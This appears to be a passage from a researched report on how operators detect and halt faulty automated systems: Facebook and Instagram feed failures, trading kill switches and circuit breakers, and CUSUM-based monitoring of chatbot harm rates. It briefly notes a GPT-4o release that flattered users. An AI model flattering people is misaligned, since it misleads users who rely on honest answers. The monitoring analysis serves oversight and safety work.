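The engineers noticed the surge in the month it began, so a better alarm would have saved little time. But they couldn't find the cause. The bug had entered the code in 2019 and had no noticeable effect for about two years, so a search through recent changes would have missed it, and a rollback to the September 2021 version would not have removed it. The fault also came and went. Meta, Facebook's parent company, counted five separate episodes, and a test of the demotion system between episodes might well have shown nothing wrong.

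This was an ordinary software bug, not one a model had learned from users. A learned fault could take even longer to trace, because there would be no faulty line of code to find. Facebook could in principle have restricted the feed while it looked for the bug. It had emergency restrictions from the 2020 election, but several of them worked by demoting posts, and demotion had stopped working reliably.

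Meta spokesman Joe Osborne said that the bug had no meaningful long-term impact on the company's metrics, and that only a "very small" number of posts were eligible for promotion or demotion. He gave no data, as Carpenter (2022) complained in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*. Osborne's claims and the 30% rise could both be true, since a rise that size for a small group of accounts barely moves the average for the whole site. If so, the site-wide average is a poor way to judge the harm.

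Facebook had already had a similar failure in 2020, when for months it did not give groups the penalties, or "strikes", they should have received for violence and incitement. According to the House January 6 Select Committee draft, more than 10,000 groups got strikes once engineers had corrected the error, and Facebook disabled over 500 of them. When a safeguard stops working, the feed keeps running and users see no error message.

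### The Instagram Reels error

Meta acted much faster in February 2025, when many violent clips appeared in Reels, Instagram's short-video feed. Users reported seeing gore even with the "Sensitive Content Control" on its strictest setting. PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025) lists accounts such as "PeopleDyingHub" among the sources, and some of the videos had millions of views.

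The Express Tribune's *Meta Apologizes for Surge of Graphic Content on Instagram Reels* (2025) dates Meta's announcement of a fix to Wednesday, February 26. CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* dates the apology to Thursday, a day after many of the complaints. Meta therefore responded about a day after the public outcry, but it did not explain the error or say how large it was, so the fault may have started before the outcry.

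Without knowing the cause, we can't tell whether this bug was simply easier to fix, but it was certainly easier to see. A person who opens Reels and sees a video of a killing doesn't need statistics to know that something is wrong, and anyone who had chosen the strictest filter could show that it had failed.

Meta's fix ended the surge and returned Reels to its normal state, but gore was still easy to find. Between February and April 2025, CBS News identified more than 600 Instagram accounts that posted real violence as short meme videos, some of which reached millions of viewers.

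### When the target is the problem

In January 2018 Facebook changed the News Feed's target to "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which favoured posts likely to draw comments, reactions and reshares. Facebook presented the change as a way to bring people closer to friends and family, but critics inside the company came to believe that it also spread misinformation and anger. Because the system had not malfunctioned, the two sides disagreed about whether it had a fault at all.

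Much of the internal research was about reshares. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021) describes an April 2019 report by a Facebook data scientist on "deep reshares", which are posts that reach a user through a chain of people but come from an author the user has no connection to. The data scientist estimated that controls on them would cut political misinformation in links by 25% and in photos by half. The report's example was a doctored video that made the politician Nancy Pelosi sound drunk, which had gotten nearly half of its views from deep reshares.

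Some safety staff wanted to make the controls permanent. A former employee said Facebook accepted them only as a temporary measure. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone responded that the controls were "so blunt" that they also reduced positive and harmless speech, and that the company therefore used them sparingly.

MSI also became a reason to hold back other safeguards. It measured engagement, so a safeguard that showed people fewer engaging posts was bound to lower it. In April 2020 Zuckerberg considered a plan to demote posts that were likely to break the rules. According to the House January 6 Select Committee draft, he limited the strength of the demotion because he worried about its effect on MSI, and later allowed full strength only in emergencies. Many employees complained that leaders were sceptical of anything that might reduce engagement or growth.

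Meta's fullest answer came from its head of integrity in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021). According to Rosen, Facebook began phasing out models in late 2019 that raised posts because users were likely to reshare them. The change applied to political and social issues and was still in force in October 2021. Meta thereby concedes part of the critics' case, but the change began nearly two years after the company introduced the new target.

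Facebook could drop a change to the feed sooner when users could see it and object to it, which they can hardly do with a new weight in a formula. In March 2018 it ended a test that had split the News Feed in two, with friends and family in one half and companies and media in the other. Vanian (2018), in *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test*, reports that the test had run for months and ended because of users' feedback.

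### "Break glass" measures

Around the US presidential election of November 2020, Facebook restricted its recommenders without shutting them down. Staff had prepared 63 emergency measures, which they called "break the glass" measures. Most of the list remains secret. Dean Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, who helped write the House committee's draft, notes that it describes 12 of them with dates. These are six of the twelve:

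| Measure | On | Off | On again | Off again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demote posts in proportion to their predicted chance of breaking the rules on hate or violence | October 20–29, in steps | December 3 | After January 6 | January 25 |
| Freeze comments in groups with high rates of hate and incitement | Late October | December 1 | After January 6 | January 29 |
| Slow the spread of links to unfamiliar websites | October 9 | December 10 | No | – |
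| Demote users who repeatedly post misinformation | November 5 | December 3 | January 14 | January 29 |
| Favour higher-quality news publishers | November 7 | December 10 | January 13 | February 16 |
| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | October 4 | Stayed on | – | – |

The first measure shows why a partial restriction can do more than a ban. It moves a post with a 10% chance of being hate speech down the feed by 10%. Facebook normally acted automatically only at a setting where 95% of flagged posts were hate speech. An employee estimated that this caught about 1% of the hate speech on the site. To catch even 10%, Facebook would have had to use a setting where more than three in four flagged posts were not hate speech. It could hardly delete posts with that many errors, but it could move them down a little.

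By early December Facebook's measures of violent incitement had fallen to their pre-election levels, and the company began lifting the restrictions. The House January 6 Select Committee draft counts at least 34 rolled back, while the Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), drawing on an internal spreadsheet, reported up to 22. Staff switched off three by mistake, including the freeze on comments, and the company decided not to restore them because the error was "not likely to be obvious".

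Meanwhile, "Stop the Steal" groups, which claimed that Donald Trump had won the election, were spreading. Facebook had removed the first on November 5, when it had over 360,000 members. By the end of November there had been 321 such groups, and Facebook had acted against 43 of them. In a later internal analysis, quoted by Fortune (2021), Facebook admitted that it had at first focused on individual rule violations and so overlooked the harm done by the network as a whole. When the company lifted the restrictions, it relied on measures that did not capture this movement.

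Rioters entered the Capitol just after 2 p.m. on January 6, 2021. Facebook managers approved more measures at emergency meetings later that day. The company restored some old restrictions at once, but it took until January 14 to resume demoting users who repeatedly posted misinformation, even though it had used that measure only six weeks earlier.

It is unclear whether keeping the measures on would have changed anything. Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook had handled them, since the rioters were responsible and many of the measures had stayed in place until the inauguration. Frances Haugen, a former employee who gave regulators thousands of pages of internal documents, said the company had removed the measures too soon. The documents support her on the timing, but they can't show what would have happened if the measures had stayed on. "Stop the Steal" had grown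 quickly in November, when most of the measures were on.

The measures also reduced Facebook's growth. One limited how many people a user could invite to a group each day. In February 2021 an internal assessment found that lower limits cut confirmed invitations by 16% to 29% and daily active groups by 1% to 2%, with no statistically significant benefit on the outcomes the company cared about most. According to the same assessment, the limit had slowed 400 people in the first "Stop the Steal" group on November 4. A benefit confined to a few dangerous groups would be hard to detect in an average over all groups. Facebook decided to reserve the limit for emergencies.

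### What a chronological feed costs

Microsoft could take Tay offline and leave Twitter running, but a social network has to put posts in some order, so switching off its recommender means replacing it. The usual replacement is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Companies sometimes withdraw a single feature, as TikTok did with the rewards scheme in TikTok Lite, but they can't withdraw the main feed without withdrawing the product.

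Facebook's evidence suggests that people use a chronological feed less. In documents published by Gizmodo, an employee wrote that "usage and engagement immediately drops" when Facebook disables ranking. The employee also thought that ranking made people's overall experience worse, so lower usage doesn't prove that the product is worse. Birchtree's *Facebook Switched to a Reverse-Chronological Timeline* describes a 2018 internal test in which engagement fell and people hid 50% more posts, but advertising revenue rose because users scrolled further. The commercial case against a chronological fallback is therefore weaker than the drop in engagement suggests, at least in the short run.

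The best evidence on safety comes from an experiment during the 2020 election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The volunteers spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarization did not change measurably. The share of Facebook content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half (Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

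That first result is evidence against treating a chronological feed as the safe option. Ranking promotes gripping posts, but it also demotes misinformation, and switching to a chronological feed removes both effects.

Meta's emergency measures complicate the comparison, because many of them were on for part of the experiment, which ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found that the share of Facebook news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in roughly the same period. The ordinary feed in the experiment therefore had less untrustworthy news than usual. The experimenters stand by their results and say they had warned against simple readings of them.

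The experiment found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so switching to a chronological feed would raise the share of such content by about 69% ($1 / 0.591$). As a rough estimate, if the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout and left the chronological feed alone, the ratio without them would be $0.591 / 0.76 \approx 0.78$, and switching would raise the share by about 29% ($1 / 0.78$). The 2021 ranking fault raised views of repeat offenders by up to 30%. These figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that turning off ranking to stop that fault could have done about as much harm as the fault.

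### What remains after the algorithm is off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks, without X's involvement. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports that, among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by about 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. Switching it off had no measurable effect on people already using the ranked feed, although this group was about three times as large. This difference suggests another explanation for the absence of any effect on attitudes in 2020, which had seemed to show that feed algorithms matter little to politics.

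The likely reason is that the algorithm had changed whom people followed. Of those who moved to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological one. People keep following such accounts when they switch back, so they still see the posts. A chronological fallback can therefore preserve some of a faulty recommender's effects. To undo them, an operator would have to work out which follows the fault had caused and ask users to reconsider them.

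The evidence is mixed. In a study published in July 2026, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed posts by untrustworthy sources from some volunteers' feeds during the 2020 election. This cut exposure by about 70% but had no measurable effect on beliefs or attitudes, even among the people who had seen the most of these posts. If that holds generally, a few months of a fault like Facebook's may affect people's opinions less than critics fear. But UTS points out that the comparison group again benefited from the emergency measures, and that the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a user saw each day. The experiment also tested attitudes, and a feed can do harm without changing anyone's politics, as Reels did when it showed users gore.

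Meta may now find it harder to notice a fault like the one in 2021, which engineers spotted through a surge in posts from accounts that fact-checkers had flagged. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in April 2025. The replacement, Community Notes, relies on users to add context, and their notes usually appear after a post has spread widely. In March 2026 Meta's Oversight Board judged it an inadequate substitute.

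The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) makes a proposal that would help with slow changes. It recommends that platforms exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months and compare them with everyone else. A group that had kept the pre-2018 ranking could have given Facebook a direct measure of MSI's effects. This method would have been much less useful against the ranking bug, which had been in the code since 2019, because a comparison group set up in early 2021 would probably have had the bug too.

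## How do trading systems stop within seconds, and when has that gone wrong?

On May 6, 2010, during a stock market crash, a Chicago futures exchange automatically paused trading in its main share-index contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop its own software and lost over $460 million.

Most trading programs in cases like these followed fixed rules rather than learning from users. They are still a useful comparison for live-learning systems because they react to a live environment faster than anyone can follow, and because markets have the longest record of automatic stops. A trading firm can block its own orders, and an exchange can halt trading for everybody.

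### Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, traced the failure of August 1 in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function with the name Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
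2. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. They did not test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the software flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of SMARS's eight servers, and nobody checked.
4. On August 1, orders with that flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending child orders for customers whose orders Knight had already filled.

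To fill 212 customer orders, Knight's router, SMARS, sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes, according to the SEC's summary of the case. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost an average of about $10 million on these positions for each minute the router ran.

Knight could have noticed the fault before it lost any money. From 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Almost as soon as trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Knight spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause.

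Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS, its order router, so its engineers tried to repair it while it was trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This rollback made things worse because those servers still contained Power Peg and now began running it. Switching off the router would have stopped the orders, whatever was causing them. The same reasoning applies to Microsoft's decision to take Tay offline without a full diagnosis, though Microsoft had less to lose.

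An automatic limit would probably have worked even faster. The account where the shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in the first second.

Knight also had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk used leftover test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too.

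### What the rules require

Knight broke the SEC's market access rule, 15c3-5, which had applied to it for about a year. The rule requires a broker to reject orders that would take it or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, that are the wrong size or price, or that look like duplicates. These checks happen before an order reaches the market, so they can prevent a loss. The rule's text, in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, also requires a yearly review and a certificate from the chief executive. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that the broker must keep the controls under its own "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions.

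Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's controls, checked that they worked and concluded that the firm met the rule, but they never considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply. It should have stated that the firm's controls did comply, but nobody noticed the drafting error. After the collapse, the SEC fined Knight $12 million.

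The EU's rules go into more detail about stopping. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6, applies to firms that trade by algorithm. Its main requirements are:

- Before releasing or substantially updating an algorithm, the firm tests it away from the live market. Someone whom senior management has chosen for the job must authorise the release, and the firm sets limits on the size and number of orders.
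- While the algorithm is trading, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team watch it. Their system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.
- If a strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system shuts off automatically and stays off until a designated employee turns it back on.
- The firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange.

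Firms asked whether the last requirement meant a single button. In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) answered that a firm could use a combination of switches and procedures, as long as one decision was enough to withdraw everything. Firms must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, which a sudden stop can do.

RTS 6 does not mention artificial intelligence, but ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) extends its logic to trading programs that learn. Under the briefing, which is not binding, a firm should consider testing again after it retrains a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody has tested, but it gives no figure for how much drift is too much. A trading firm that retrained its model every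 five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, would have reason to consider retesting about five times a day.

ESMA also says that some firms use reinforcement learning or generative AI to decide what to trade and pass that signal to a conventional algorithm that places the orders, often with no person in between. It wants firms to take these signals into account when they set their "hard blocks", the limits that a trader cannot override. Where possible, it wants firms to write the limits directly into the algorithm, which would prevent the learning program from raising them, though it could still choose a bad trade.

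ESMA also recommends a check that would have caught Knight's fault. When a program splits an order into child orders, the firm should compare the child orders' running total with the original order, so that the program cannot get stuck in a loop.

Compliance is uneven even among specialists. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined how a sample of trading firms followed RTS 6. A summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, lists inconsistent testing records and unclear ownership of controls among the weaknesses. If nobody clearly owns a control, it is unclear who may loosen it or who has to respond when it goes off.

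### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, and so created an order for $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) follows the order through the bank's systems:

| What happened | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader entered the order | $444 billion |
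| Hard blocks stopped part of it | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected a further part | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended more while it was trading | $163 billion |
| The bank sold shares before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the mistaken order, while warnings that relied on a person's judgement stopped none of it. At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warning messages. The trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling, and overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override. A second box gave the order's remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

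The trader had some reason to think the order was right. An external data feed had failed, so the field where the trader checked the order's value showed minus 58 million, which looked like the intended sale. Because of the same failure, the most useful warning showed a message that the order's total value could not be found, instead of the value itself.

People elsewhere in the bank also missed the alarms. The team that normally watched such orders had handed over to another desk six minutes before the mistake because of staff leave. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. It was busy answering clients who wanted to know why the market was falling, and at first did not connect the fall with Citigroup. A separate monitoring team had software that filtered out all but eight of the alerts. The team emailed the desk 20 minutes after the trader had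 cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The trader noticed the problem at 9:07, when the bank's risk system showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction. Cancelling the order took several attempts, and it stopped at 9:10:30, almost 14 minutes after it began trading. A broad index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% in the first five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined the bank another £33.9 million in its own *Final Notice* (2024).

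Two existing controls could have reduced the damage or prevented it. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of an order since 2013, but the bank never introduced it in London. The FCA found that this block would have cancelled the whole order. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. Staff raised that limit to 15% in March 2020, which was sensible because the pandemic's large price swings were triggering too many alarms. But nobody was responsible for lowering it again, and it went unreviewed for more than two years.

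ESMA's 2026 briefing recommends requiring traders to do something deliberate to override a warning, such as retyping the order. That would make it harder to dismiss 711 messages with one click. It wouldn't help if the warnings were usually wrong and traders had learned to retype orders without thinking.

### Pausing a whole market

If a firm fails to stop its own program, an exchange can halt trading for everyone. The best-known success is the five-second pause of May 2010. Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange involved, described it to the US Senate two weeks later (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010).

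The contract was the E-mini, which lets investors bet on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Many investors had placed stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. At 1,062 points, a stop order for 150 contracts pushed the price down to 1,060.25. That set off more stop orders, which took the price to 1,059. Another order for 150 contracts then took it to 1,056, where there were still more stop orders. The price fell the last six points in about a second as each sale triggered the next.

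The exchange's software was designed to detect this pattern. If the waiting stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six points, or about half a percent, the software stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. During the pause, traders could still enter new orders at a stated price and change or cancel old ones. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes.

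Duffy had an interest in praising his company's technology, and a single episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. But the regulators also reported that selling pressure eased and buyers returned after the pause, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They added that the program behind the largest sale, which belonged to a fund manager, kept selling for about five more minutes as the market rose.

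Shares had no such coordinated pause. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several companies, but their prices kept falling elsewhere, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent. Duffy believed that orders had moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers and no similar rule. The market-wide circuit breakers did not operate because the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10%, and at that time of day only a 20% fall would have stopped trading.

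Regulators later lowered those limits. According to JD Supra's *Refresher on U.S. Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*, US stock, options and futures markets now halt when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. A 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes after 3:25 p.m.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% circuit breaker halted trading on four days. Market-wide breakers had halted trading only once before, in 1997. According to Sidley's *2020 Hindsight* (2020), prices rose slightly after each halt. On the first three days they then fell again and closed lower than at the halt, and on the fourth the S&P 500 still closed more than 5% down.

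This does not mean that the breakers failed, because investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less. A pause can interrupt a chain of automatic sales, but it can't undo bad news. After 2010, members of an official advisory committee said that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

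Two studies examined the trading halts of March 2020. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more widely right after trading resumed and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But investors also traded more and bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, whose members have an interest in showing that their safeguards work, found that selling pressure eased on average after the halts. Neither study could observe what would have happened on those mornings without a halt.

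### When halts made things worse

After the 2010 crash, US regulators also introduced short trading pauses for individual shares and funds whose prices move too far too quickly. On August 24, 2015, there were 1,278 of these pauses. More than 80% of them involved exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*.

An exchange-traded fund, or ETF, owns a collection of shares and is itself traded like a share. Its price normally stays close to the value of what it owns, because traders buy the fund when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. That morning they often could not work out the value, because safeguards against a crash had delayed the opening of nearly half of the ETFs' underlying shares on the New York Stock Exchange, according to the SEC findings described in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24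 market slide*. ETF prices plunged as traders reacted, and the plunge triggered another safeguard, the pauses.

Halts were not the only cause of the volatility. A large fund that tracks Nasdaq companies also swung violently, which late openings in New York can't easily explain. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC researchers Gerig and Murphy attribute the pauses to a surge in trading while fewer people were offering to buy or sell. The SEC still concluded that opening procedures and trading rules had made the day more volatile, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

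China had a worse experience with market-wide breakers, which it introduced on January 4, 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the main index of large Chinese companies moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The index reached both limits on the first day. On January 7 it reached both within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

Shares were falling for other reasons too, including worries about the currency, but the two limits were too close together. After a 5% fall, prices had to drop only another 2.1% to close the market ($0.93 / 0.95 \approx 0.979$), so anyone who still wanted to sell that day had reason to do it as soon as trading resumed. In the United States, prices must fall about another 6.5% after reaching the first limit to reach the second.

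Economists call it a magnet effect when the price falls faster as it nears the limit because investors expect a halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen even if nobody panics. In the paper's model, some investors are more optimistic than others and borrow money to buy extra shares. They can tolerate the debt as long as they can sell at any time. Because they can't sell during a halt, a further fall could ruin them, so they sell shares to repay their loans before trading stops. The more pessimistic investors will buy those shares only at a lower price.

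Everyone can work this out in advance, so the expected drop lowers the price before it reaches the limit. It also makes the price more volatile and more likely to hit the limit than it would be without a circuit breaker. The effect grows as the price approaches the limit.

WFE's researchers, however, found that in March 2020 traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. One possible reason is that the American halts lasted 15 minutes, whereas in the basic version of the model the market stays closed for the rest of the day, as it did in China after a 7% fall. The danger may therefore depend on how long traders expect the market to stay closed.

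### What chatbots lack

Trading systems can stop quickly because their losses can be measured in numbers. A firm can calculate its position in dollars at any moment, and a position far too large is a problem whatever caused it. Most of the harm a chatbot can do has no similar measure. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, none of its deployment tests measured flattery. A company can build such a measure, but it has to know which fault to look for, and someone has to decide how much harm a given amount of flattery does.

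Exchanges also match trades centrally. Every E-mini trade passes through one system, so one pause stops them all. A chatbot company can shut off its own service in a similar way, but its users can move to another chatbot, just as orders for Accenture's shares moved to other exchanges in 2010.

Market-wide halts also depend on agreed limits. US exchanges all stop trading at the same percentages, published in advance, so nobody has to argue during a 7% fall about whether it is serious. Chatbot companies have not agreed on a figure at which they would all stop.

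Even with all three, a five-second pause would not fix a faulty chatbot. The E-mini recovered because buyers used the pause to place orders, but a model with bad weights would give the same answers after the pause. The magnet effect is less of a worry for chatbots, because it arises when investors who leave late lose money, and few chatbot users would lose money that way.

The EU's rule on repeated trades would be easier to copy, because it needs only a count and a designated person. When Grok's image output surged at the end of 2025, a limit on the number of images could have switched the feature off within days, without anyone having to judge what they showed. A named employee would then have had to decide whether to turn it back on. The same limit would switch off a harmless feature that suddenly became popular, so the company would have to weigh the risk of false alarms when setting it.

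## How quickly can a harmful change be detected?

A chatbot company that checked 100 replies a second without error could detect a rise in harmful replies from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000 within about two minutes. Detecting a rise of only 10% from the same starting rate would take about nine hours. By contrast, Anthropic took 30 days to fix a fault that began degrading some answers from its chatbot Claude in August 2025, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

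The first two figures come from the theory of quickest change detection, the statistical study of the fastest reliable ways to detect a change in a stream of data. The theory assumes that the operator has a clean measurement, such as a trading firm's total position in dollars. Chatbot companies rarely have one, which explains much of the difference between detection in minutes and detection in weeks.

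### A running score

Observations arrive one at a time, and the process that produces them changes at some unknown moment. The operator needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. Statisticians judge such a rule by its detection delay and its run length to false alarm, which is the average number of observations before the alarm sounds when nothing has changed.

The simplest rule looks at each new observation alone and sounds the alarm if it is extreme enough. This catches large jumps but throws away everything seen before. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead, a method now called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set it out as follows. Let $f_0(x)$ be the probability of an observation $x$ before the change and $f_1(x)$ its probability afterwards. Each observation earns a score

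$$\ell(x) = \log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

which is positive if the observation is more typical of the changed process and negative if it is more typical of the old one. The running total is

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)), \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

and the alarm sounds when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. Because the total never goes below zero, a system cannot build up credit from months of good behaviour that would hide a later failure.

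Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with random numbers whose average shifts from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th observation. The shift is a tenth of the numbers' usual spread, too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected it 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but would also have set off a false alarm at observation 112.

After a change, the total rises on average by a fixed amount per observation. This amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D$, which measures how much information one observation carries about whether the change has happened. If the operator wants at least $\gamma$ observations between false alarms, a threshold of $\log\gamma$ is enough, so the delay is roughly

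$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{D}.$$

No rule can have a much shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, where the worst case covers any time of change and any data before it. The survey *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) credits Gary Lorden with the first proof, in 1971, and George Moustakides with the full result, in 1986. Lorden showed that CUSUM's worst-case delay is nearly the shortest possible when false alarms must be very rare. Moustakides showed that it is exactly the shortest possible for any limit on how often false alarms occur. Both proofs assume that the observations are independent and that the operator knows the distribution of the data before and after the change.

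### A worked example

Suppose that 0.1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful and that a faulty update raises this to 0.3%. The company checks replies for harm using a yes-or-no version of CUSUM (cumulative sum) and accepts one false alarm per 10 million replies checked. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes how hospitals use the same version to monitor surgeons' results.

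Each harmful reply adds $\log(0.003/0.001) \approx 1.10$ to the total, and each harmless one subtracts $\log(0.999/0.997) \approx 0.0020$, so about 550 harmless replies cancel one harmful reply. Before the fault, 1,000 replies move the total by about $1.10 - 2.00 = -0.90$, which keeps it near zero. Afterwards they move it by about $3.30 - 2.00 = +1.30$. The threshold is $\log 10^7 \approx 16.1$, and at 1.30 per thousand the total gets there after about 12,400 replies. The formula gives the same answer:

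$$\frac{\log 10^7}{0.003\log 3 + 0.997\log(0.997/0.999)} \approx \frac{16.12}{0.001298} \approx 12{,}400.$$

In that many replies, the company would expect to find about 37 harmful ones instead of the usual 12.

Cutting false alarms a hundredfold, to one per billion replies, raises the threshold only from 16.1 to 20.7. The company then needs about 16,000 replies to detect the fault, or 29% more. A smaller fault takes far more replies to detect, about 3.3 million if harmful replies rise from 0.1% to only 0.11%. When the rise is small, halving it roughly quadruples the wait.

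How long this takes depends on how many replies the company checks:

| Replies checked | Rise to 0.3% | Rise to 0.3%, a hundredfold fewer false alarms | Rise to 0.11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a second | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 9 hours |
| 1 a second | 3.4 hours | 4.4 hours | 38 days |
| 1,000 a day | 12 days | 16 days | 9 years |

These figures are on the high side because a threshold of $\log\gamma$ is stricter than necessary. In this example, it would produce a false alarm less than once in 10 billion replies. A company that used simulations to find the threshold for a false alarm rate of exactly one in 10 million replies would need about 6,300 replies to catch the larger rise and about 610,000 to catch the smaller one. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold would then raise the 6,300 replies to 9,800, an increase of about 55%, which is still small compared with the reduction in false alarms.

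The time between false alarms also depends on how fast the system replies. At 100 replies a second, one false alarm in 10 million replies means one every 28 hours, and staff would soon stop taking the alarm seriously. The hundredfold cut makes it one every four months and adds less than a minute to the delay. At 1,000 replies a day, one in 10 million is one every 27 years, and the company could reasonably tolerate a higher rate. The right threshold depends on how much harm a needless stop does compared with a late one.

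The table counts only the replies that the company checks, but users receive all of them. Suppose the company sends 100 million replies a day and checks one a second. During the 3.4 hours before the alarm, it would send over 14 million replies, about 29,000 of them harmful because of the fault. Doubling the number of checks would halve the number of these harmful replies.

A live-learning system's update interval also limits how much evidence can be collected on each version. If a model updates every five hours, as Cursor's Composer did, checking one reply a second gives 18,000 observations per version, enough to detect a tripling in the rate of harm before the next update. To detect the rise to 0.11%, the company would have to pool evidence from about 185 versions.

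### Why real alarms are slower

The example assumes that someone knows at once whether a reply was harmful. Bad code may fail within minutes, but bad advice about a debt or a medicine may not cause harm until weeks later. Any wait to find out whether a reply was harmful adds directly to the delay.

Companies can also use complaints to detect harmful changes, but *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes users' reports of failures as sparse and noisy. Users disagree with each other, blame the wrong cause, or report a preference as a safety problem. The paper's method uses such reports to improve a safety filter, and it stayed robust when the researchers reversed 20% of the labels. However, it still depends on users noticing failures and reporting them.

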